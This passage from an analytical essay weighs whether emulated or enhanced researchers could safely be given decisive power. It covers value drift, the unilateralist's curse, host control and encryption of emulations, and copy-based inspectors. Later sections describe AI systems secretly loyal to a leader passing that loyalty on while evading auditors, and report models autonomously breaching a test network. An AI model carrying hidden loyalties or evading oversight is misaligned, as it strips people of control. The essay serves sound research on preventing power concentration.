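The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. DeCelles and colleagues studied moral identity and the feeling of power, whereas the Swiss study measured honesty with a personality test and gave leaders control over other people's money. Bendahan's team criticises much of the earlier research for asking people to imagine having power, with little or nothing at stake.

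Such research has also had trouble with replication. Power posing is the claim that standing in a dominant posture changes people's hormones and makes them behave more powerfully. Gelman (2016), in *More power posing*, quotes a replication that found no significant effect on hormones or on any of three behavioural tasks. More than thirty studies had reported success, but journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. The psychologists Joe Simmons and Uri Simonsohn, writing on their blog Data Colada, therefore looked at how the significant results were distributed. A real effect should produce more very strong results than barely significant ones. They didn't find that pattern, and concluded that the effect was either absent or too small for the existing studies to detect.

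The problem extends beyond studies of posture. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, reviewed 70 close replications of experiments in which a subtle cue was supposed to change how people behaved. Only 17% found a significant effect in the original direction, and 94% found a smaller effect than the original study had. The review wasn't specifically about power, but it is a reason to discount any study that only makes people feel powerful for a few minutes.

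The Swiss experiments avoid this weakness because their leaders had real control and real money. There were only two experiments, though, both on students at one kind of school. They make it reasonable to expect that some people who sincerely endorse a rule will break it once they have more to gain, but they can't show how often carefully chosen researchers would do so after years in charge.

### Values after centuries of work

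An emulation would also have far more time to change than any experiment could cover. Running at a thousand times human speed, it would live through 122 years, the longest documented human lifespan, in about six weeks, and nobody knows what happens to a person's values after that long.

Loneliness might make the changes worse, because the researchers could hold normal conversations only with other emulations. Some people think this is manageable, because human foragers lived in small bands, and hardware that could run one researcher very fast could run ten at a tenth of the speed. Researchers in a small group would probably stay saner than one working alone. But they might also all change in the same way, with nobody outside the group to point it out.

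Readers of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post by the researcher Cole Wyeth, argued about whether such changes in values would be bad. One reader no longer shared all the values they had held ten years earlier, and expected a fast copy of themselves to diverge quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. The reader guessed that about 70% of this endorsement is a tautology, since the person judging already has the new values, and that only about 10% reflects changes the earlier person would have approved in advance.

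The percentages are invented, but the distinction is useful. Outsiders who agreed to trust a researcher because of the values she had on the day of the scan would want to know whether the woman they chose would have approved of her changes two centuries later. They would gain nothing from her later self's approval. Wyeth expects an emulation of a decent person to always care at least a little about the original, but accepts that it would tend to drift and would have to keep studying the original to act on her behalf. Resetting copies to a saved state would prevent the drift, but the copies would lose whatever they had learned since.

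Deliberate enhancement could change values much faster. Suppose the emulations don't understand brains well enough to redesign them, so they make a hundred copies, alter each one at random, and keep the one that does best on tests of intelligence. They then do the same with the winner. Even if the alterations that raise intelligence have no connection with kindness, each winner also carries a random change in kindness. Over ten rounds, these changes would typically add up to about three times the change from a single round.

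Even a weak negative correlation between changes in intelligence and changes in kindness would be harmful. The smartest of a hundred altered copies is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average copy in intelligence. If the correlation were −0.1, selecting that copy would lower kindness by a quarter of a standard deviation each round, or 2.5 standard deviations over ten rounds. The emulations could slow down and have each smarter generation look for ways to prevent the drift, or they could stop after a few rounds and use their added intelligence to build an aligned AI. Both plans require them to notice the drift while they still care about preventing it.

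Such a project might also attract the wrong people. Scanning would destroy the volunteer's brain, so the first volunteers would probably be unusually willing to take risks. Anyone who then tried to evolve smarter versions of themselves would have to accept creating many damaged copies. Cautious people would be more likely to drop out at both stages. A single sponsor that could pick from many volunteers would have a better chance of avoiding this than a market open to anyone who could pay.

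Biologically enhanced researchers would be easier to judge in this respect because they would live at normal human speed among unenhanced people, who would have decades to observe how they changed.

### The argument over carefully chosen uploads

In a post, Wyeth proposes aligning an AI by training it to imitate one person so closely that it becomes an emulation of that person. In the discussion, Wyeth suggested that a small team of early emulations might then perform a pivotal act, and several readers asked what would keep the team from abusing its position.

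One reader had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, but was just as afraid of sincere believers. Some of the reader's ancestors had been free to worship as they liked, yet left to found communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. Wyeth's answer was to emulate more than ten people, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms. That might work against a few sociopaths, but it wouldn't work if all the members shared the same mistaken ideal, which is a real possibility if one sponsor picks them for their devotion to a cause.

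Wei Dai objected that people might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies, or waste most of what the future could offer. Wyeth suggested choosing the first few batches for philosophical ability, so that they wouldn't lock in a misconception. Dai agreed that this would help but expected it to create opposition, because good philosophers aren't typical of humanity. They are much more likely to be atheists, for example, and billions of religious people might not want atheists to decide the future for them.

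Dai also asked why the first people to be emulated would emulate everyone else once they had power. Wyeth couldn't guarantee it, but expected to use the second batch for "a lot of rationalists" (people from the online community around the forum LessWrong) and not to become a singleton. This answer shows how power could become concentrated without bad intentions, because someone who hands power to the people they most respect will usually choose people who think as they do.

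Wyeth and Wei Dai disagreed less than this suggests. Wyeth said a long pause in AI development with intelligence enhancement "sounds great" but doubted a very long one was achievable. Wei Dai also favours a pause together with human enhancement. His own plan was to pause AI until people understood how to make progress in philosophy, and then build an AI that was very good at it. He thought uploading carefully selected candidates seemed "somewhat ok", though a lot scarier than that plan.

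Dai gave two reasons for being scared. The first was that power corrupts, and the second was that selfish values might turn out to be correct, or might be where careful reflection tends to lead. The researchers could then start out generous, think honestly for a thousand years and conclude that they ought to favour themselves. A test for corruption would not detect this, because nothing would have gone wrong with their reasoning.

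### When well-meaning people disagree

Researchers who kept their original values could still be wrong about what to do. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe one way this happens in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In their scenario, any one of several people could act alone in a way that would affect everyone. All of them want what is best, but each has to estimate whether the act would be good, and the estimates differ. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high.

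Suppose that ten well-meaning groups could each release a powerful AI that would be disastrous, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group releases it. Each group would have to cut its chance of error to about 1% to bring the combined risk back down to 10%.

Bidders at an auction face the same problem. The winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people who could act alone should likewise ask why nobody else has done so. They should share their evidence if they can, and otherwise lean towards what the whole group would decide, for example by majority vote.

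Voting greatly reduces errors when people make mistakes independently. If ten people each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. But ten copies of one researcher would have the same training and blind spots. If they always made the same mistakes, their unanimous vote would be no more reliable than one copy's opinion, though the voters might find it far more convincing.

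A single group with a decisive advantage would escape the curse in its original form, because nobody else could act. This is an argument for having one careful group instead of ten. But a group in control of the world would make many decisions. If ten of them were irreversible, each with an independent 10% chance of a terrible mistake, the group would have the same 65% chance of making at least one such mistake. The chance of error may also be higher than 10%. Wei Dai has come to think that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy, and emulated researchers would have few precedents to learn from.

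Letting any group veto an action can also lead to excessive caution. If any of ten groups can block a beneficial act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. Bensinger's complaint about adding partners and procedures to careful projects concerns this kind of error. A majority vote makes both harmful acts and mistaken vetoes less likely, but the majority needs some way to make the minority comply.

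### Promises to hand power back

The group could reduce these dangers by promising to give up its power once it had made the world safe. George Washington resigned his command in 1783. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and dictator for life two years later. The people around them could not have been certain beforehand what either man would do.

The group would need other people's cooperation before it gained power but might not need it afterwards. It could sincerely promise to hand over power and still find a good reason to delay, because the world would never be completely safe and the researchers might see better than anyone what could still go wrong. The promise would be even harder to keep if the researchers ran much faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, researchers who promised to hand over power after two years would have to keep their word for 2,000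 years of their own lives.

The CEV plan is partly meant to avoid relying on such a promise, because the programmers would leave the decisions to an AI instead of governing and then retiring. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

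Two of Yudkowsky's stated aims were to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who wrote the program. In principle, if every project planned to build the same AI and counted everyone's wishes equally, nobody would gain from finishing first. A rival could then let the careful group win, which would make a race much less dangerous.

However, the rival would have to believe that the finished AI really did this. A government's vote count is fairly easy to check because the ballots exist, but nobody can inspect what eight billion people would want if they were wiser. If the AI reached a surprising conclusion, an honest calculation and a slightly biased one could look the same from outside. The researchers who had built the AI would be best able to tell the difference.

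Pettit's argument is an objection here too, because a master who always provides what the slave would want on reflection is still a master. Yudkowsky wanted people to remain in charge of their own destiny, and saw the extrapolation as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself. But the AI would change course if it predicted that wiser versions of people would object, not necessarily if the actual people objected. To escape domination, people would need to be able to stop the AI themselves, even when it was right and they were wrong.

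The Baruch Plan faced a simpler version of the problem, because each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The United States would give up its bombs only once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began. A group of researchers that promised to share its power after ending the danger would, like the United States, be asking others to accept its power until its condition was met.

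The promise would be more believable if the group gave up some power while it still needed other people. It could publish its safety methods as it discovered them, or let people it hadn't chosen make some of the decisions from the start. These steps would convince people because a group planning to seize power would find them much harder to take than a group that meant what it said. But they work by weakening the group, so a group that took enough of them to be fully trusted might no longer be able to perform a pivotal act alone.

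### The case for trusting the group

The best argument for trusting the group is that whoever would otherwise lead AI development might be less trustworthy. Few companies or governments choose their leaders for honesty or for caution about AI, and ambitious people are more likely to seek those positions. Salamon, Yudkowsky and Soares all want candidates to be screened for good character before they gain power, when they have less reason to fake it and a sponsor can still reject them.

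A sponsor could also test candidates far more thoroughly than voters can test a politician. Suppose a fifth of candidates would stay trustworthy with great power, roughly the share of powerful leaders in the second Swiss experiment who never chose selfishly. If a test passed 90% of the trustworthy candidates and 10% of the rest, 69% of those who passed would be trustworthy. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise this to 95%. The sponsor could test emulations by putting copies of them in realistic positions of power and watching what they did.

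Choosing several different people would help. If ten people had each passed one test, there would be an 84% chance that at least six were trustworthy. If the sponsor instead made ten copies of one person who had passed, there would be a 31% chance that the whole group was untrustworthy.

Real tests would probably do worse than this. People who suspected they were being tested would behave well in every test, so a second test would add much less than the first. No test lasting a few weeks could show what a person would be like after a thousand years. Still, a sponsor could use imperfect tests to choose people better than chance would, and its competitors may not do even that.

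Whether good intentions are enough to justify creating the group depends on how likely someone else is to gain the same power. Suppose the chosen group has a 10% chance of abusing a decisive advantage, and the next group in line has a 40% chance. If somebody is certain to get the advantage, backing the chosen group cuts the chance of abuse from 40% to 10%. If there is an 80% chance that otherwise nobody would get it, the chance of abuse without the group is only 8%, and creating the group raises it slightly, to 10%.

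These figures leave out the danger from AI itself, which is the reason for creating the group. If the group alone could prevent a large risk of extinction, an extra two percentage points would be small by comparison. But during a lasting international halt, with that risk under control and no rival close to a decisive advantage, giving anyone such an advantage would be much harder to justify, however good their intentions.

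## Limits that do not depend on the group's intentions

Emulated researchers can act on their intentions, good or bad, only while a computer is running them. The host, meaning whoever controls that computer, might be a company, a government or a consortium. If the researchers' work produced a decisive advantage, it might belong to the host, which would have used the researchers to get it.

### What a host can do to an emulation

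Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation's mind can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system" that runs it. A host could also copy an emulation without its ever finding out. On the definition Chomanski uses, a person is extremely vulnerable to someone if they need something to flourish that only that someone can provide and is free to withhold. An emulation needs computing power for everything it does, so it would depend on its host as a small child depends on its parents, possibly for its whole existence.

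Suppose emulated researchers work out how to build a powerful AI but refuse to tell the host. An ordinary employee could resign or go to a journalist, but the host decides whether an emulation can contact anyone, and it can also keep asking. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) describes how an attacker could save a snapshot of an emulation and try a billion approaches on it until one got the desired response. If each approach independently had a one in a thousand chance of working, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand would have a chance of over 99%. At $8,000 to $40,000 for an hour of an emulation's thinking, a thousand one-hour conversations would cost $8 million to $40 million, which is very little for a project of this size.

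Biologically enhanced researchers would have employers instead of hosts. An employer could withhold money and laboratories, but couldn't rewind a researcher who said no.

### When the researchers would gain the upper hand

The balance would shift if the researchers controlled their own computers. Sandberg has proposed giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing such a law would be as fallible and self-interested as the hosts. He would rather have hosts compete, with emulations earning wages, paying for protection, and moving to another company or country if someone treated them badly.

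Moving to another host might work once hardware is cheap, but the first emulations would cost far more to run than they could earn, so only another very rich sponsor could take one in. The old host would also have to allow the transfer, which would take 28 to 46 days for three to five petabytes at 10 gigabits per second.

Encryption is another possibility. In Christiano's scheme, the emulation and its virtual home become a single encrypted program, which the host can run but not read. Known methods would slow the program down by a factor of roughly ten billion. Christiano thought better methods might reduce this to a factor of two, though he also found 10 or 10,000 plausible. An emulation that would otherwise run at five times human speed would run at half human speed after a tenfold slowdown. It would need about five and a half years to do one day of human thinking after a 10,000-fold slowdown.

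Encryption alone would not stop the host from restoring an old snapshot of the emulation. To prevent that, a small tamper-resistant device could number and sign everything the emulation receives, and the emulation would ignore any message with the wrong number. But *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* points out that attackers have broken many secure-hardware designs. Even if the encryption and the device both worked, the host could still switch the emulation off. Encryption could therefore stop a host from extracting secrets, but it wouldn't give the researchers power of their own.

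The host could also give away its power by asking the researchers to write its security software or to design an AI that it couldn't check. They might then control the systems meant to control them. A host that let them work only on theory and read everything they wrote would be much safer, though it would get less useful work from them.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on stolen computing power

The researchers, or anyone else, might also take over computers by hacking them. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that much of the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation should be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal.

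In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains why computing power would matter so much. Today a billionaire who manages people badly will probably fail to build a successful organisation, but an emulation could turn extra computers directly into copies that share its goals. A thousand times the resources might therefore give it a thousand times the capacity. A group that could steal computers could grow without earning or raising any money. Eckersley also worried that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unpredictably.

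Whether openness helps also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think that open emulation technology would be safer if computers are secure, presumably because no single group could then keep the technology to itself. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because a thief who already had computers would also have the method. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to expect that computers can be made secure.

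They also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a problem for the plan to halt AI and wait for emulation. If chips kept improving during a halt that lasted until 2048, the first emulations might be much faster and cheaper than the ones djbinder describes. A treaty that also held back chip development would reduce this problem.

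### Computer security in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had made cyberattacks much easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and had its security design reviewed. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's models could find a way in by themselves. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Earlier that year, the Institute had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an older simulated attack from start to finish, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

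The new test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real systems can still withstand some attacks by such models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the closely related GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, but none of those in the top "Elite" category.

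These results bring the world closer to Eckersley and Sandberg's dangerous case, but breaking into a network is easier than stealing enough computing power to run an emulation. The thief would need tens of thousands of chips working closely together, probably in one data centre, and the owner could cut the power as soon as anyone noticed. The owner would also have decades before the first emulation to find and fix weaknesses using AI. Stolen chips would be more useful for running AI models, which need far fewer of them.

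Weak security would not particularly favour the researchers either. Running one emulation for an hour would cost more than 500 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack. Anyone with a good AI model could attack the host, the researchers or their rivals. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. The AI Security Institute cautions that this doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

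By Eckersley and Sandberg's argument, this is a reason to be careful about publishing a complete method for emulation. But publication might do little harm or good at first, because hardly anyone could afford the chips. It would matter more once a stolen data centre could run thousands of emulations.

### Several people and several hosts

Emulating several unrelated people would make it harder for the group to act as one, but the sponsor would get less research done than by copying only the most productive person. If that person did two units of work and each of nine others did one, ten copies of that person would do 20 units, while one copy of each of the ten people would do 11.

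A single host could undo this protection by pausing the researchers who disagreed with it and copying those who didn't. Dividing the researchers among several hosts would make this harder. If five countries each ran twenty of a hundred emulations, none could silence more than a fifth of the group. At five times human speed, the distance would barely disrupt their conversations, since a delay of 0.2 seconds on a call between continents would feel like one second. At a thousand times human speed, the same delay would feel like more than three minutes. Each country could still question its own twenty emulations in secret, so this arrangement would not protect the group's secrets.

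Giving rival groups equal access would go further by removing the lead itself, so no group could expect to have the technology to itself for years. But the rivals would have to divide the available chips and might repeat one another's work, and each would again have a reason to hurry. Equal access might also be dangerous in the way Eckersley feared, because if each group could disable the other's computers by striking first, peace would not last long. Equal access would therefore work best if both groups' computers were secure, or if each kept protected backups that would let it recover from an attack.

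### Inspectors made from copies

Shulman suggested how two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, could enforce a treaty. They would form joint inspection teams that included copies from both sides. An open-source program would run each team and protect its members from tampering. All members could examine the same sensor readings, and each would have an independent way to tell the world about a violation. Messages would have to be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them.

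The inspectors would regularly return to a saved state and forget what they had seen, so a country could let them into its most secret sites without worrying that they would help an enemy attack it.

The same method could work for a group of safety researchers. Their host, a rival government and the researchers themselves could each supply an inspector. It would then be hard for the group to build a weapon secretly, or for the host to make secret copies of the researchers. Emulated inspectors could also keep up with the researchers, which human inspectors would be far too slow to do. If the researchers ran at a thousand times human speed and human inspectors came one day a week, about 16 subjective years would pass between visits.

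The inspectors would use chips that could otherwise run researchers. With three inspectors for every ten researchers, a project with enough chips for a hundred emulations would have about 77 researchers and 23 inspectors. The inspectors could catch someone making unauthorised copies, but if they were reset often, they might miss a subtle flaw in an AI's design. Someone would also have to host the inspectors, so the other parties would need to be sure that the host couldn't alter them.

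Shulman noted that many such teams working together could produce a global singleton. The group would lose the ability to act secretly, but the inspection system might become more powerful than the group had ever been, though several parties would control it.

### Published results and capped speed

Publishing results would end the group's monopoly on its discoveries. This would do little harm if outsiders used the results to make their own AI safer, but a careless rival might use them to build a powerful AI sooner. The group could instead share sensitive results only with a few trusted institutions, though this would spread power less widely than publishing.

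Outsiders would also have to keep up with the group's work. If a hundred emulations ran at five times human speed, a few hundred experts could probably follow the important parts. At a thousand times human speed, the same hundred emulations might do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year, and most of it could be public without anyone else understanding it.

A cap on speed would prevent this, but it would also remove the advantage of having centuries to think while everyone else had years. For a group with a four-year lead, slowing from a thousand times human speed to five times would lose only about one year's worth of research at human speed if half the work had to wait for experiments, but about 345 years' worth if only a hundredth did. A cap would therefore have little effect on experimental research but would remove most of the benefit of emulation for pure theory.

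On hardware like that of 2026, emulations probably could not run faster than the cap anyway. Later the cap would need enforcement, and a group would be reluctant to accept it unless its rivals did too.

### What research on AI-enabled coups adds

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to obey. AI systems that could do all these jobs might remove this check. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal while appearing to serve the public. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI better than any human at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

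Exclusive access is the danger that applies most directly to enhanced or emulated researchers. A company's leaders or a government might keep the best minds to themselves and cite security as the reason, as Davidson and colleagues expect to happen with AI. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of systems as capable as a human expert, if those systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain. There would be far fewer enhanced or emulated researchers, because early emulations would need too many chips to reach such numbers and biologically enhanced people couldn't be copied.

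The risk of AI that is openly loyal to one leader applies only partly to emulated or enhanced researchers. Developers can train an AI to obey, but an emulation begins with the loyalties of the person it copies. Its host would have to choose an obedient person to copy, or test many copies and delete those that resisted. Biologically enhanced researchers could still refuse orders, leak documents or leave, so they would preserve some of the check on a leader's power that is lost when AI replaces people.

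Secret loyalty is more worrying, because the researchers would mainly be designing AI systems. Anyone who knew how to make an AI reliably serve humanity would probably also know how to make it serve the researchers or their host. Davidson and colleagues point out that a secretly loyal AI could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helped to build, until one of those systems was running part of the military. Outside auditors might miss this if their tools were much weaker than the project's. A small group of enhanced people could try the same thing.

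AI could also remove an important limit on a small group's power. A hundred people can't staff an army or a civil service, but they might not need to if they commanded AI systems that could do the work. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, provided they could keep other forces from intervening. They also think the most likely plotters would at first seek only moderate power, and might believe that a global catastrophe would follow if they didn't take more. Safety researchers are especially likely to believe this.

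80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds two slower mechanisms. The first is that if AI replaces most workers, governments will depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less reason to serve them. Early emulations would be too expensive to have this effect, and there would be too few enhanced people. The second is that AI could interfere with people's ability to understand what is happening and act in their own interests. In a hypothetical example, two companies' AI systems draft a governing council's proposals, evaluate its options and filter what its members read, until nearly every decision favors the companies. Enhanced researchers could gain similar influence as trusted advisers, even without lying, if nobody else could check their advice.

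Some of the suggested remedies would work for people as well as AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among independent institutions, publishing how a project uses its computing power, buying military AI from several suppliers, and protecting systems even from the executives in charge of them. An emulation project could use several hosts, report how many copies it was running, and require more than one person's approval to copy or reset anyone. Davidson and colleagues also advise against a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, which is a serious objection to putting all the researchers in one place.

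Remedies that rely on how developers make an AI are less useful for enhanced or emulated researchers. Auditors can study an AI's training data and training code, but nobody has such a record for a person. Nor can a sponsor train a researcher to refuse illegal orders as a developer can try to train a model. Auditors could look inside an emulated brain, though they might not understand what they saw, but they couldn't look inside a biologically enhanced brain in the same way. Remedies for these researchers would have to rely more on rules about who controls money, computers and weapons.

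80,000 Hours warns that people with enough power might remove such rules, and that badly executed attempts to prevent power concentration could backfire. The best time to impose limits on an emulation project would be before the first scan, when the sponsor would still need chips, electricity and permission from others. Nobody would yet know who would benefit, so even powerful people would have reason to agree to limits that might later protect them. The limits would be easier to keep if no single party could remove them. For example, they would be more secure if five countries each controlled a fifth of the computers than if one country controlled all of them and had promised to consult the other four.
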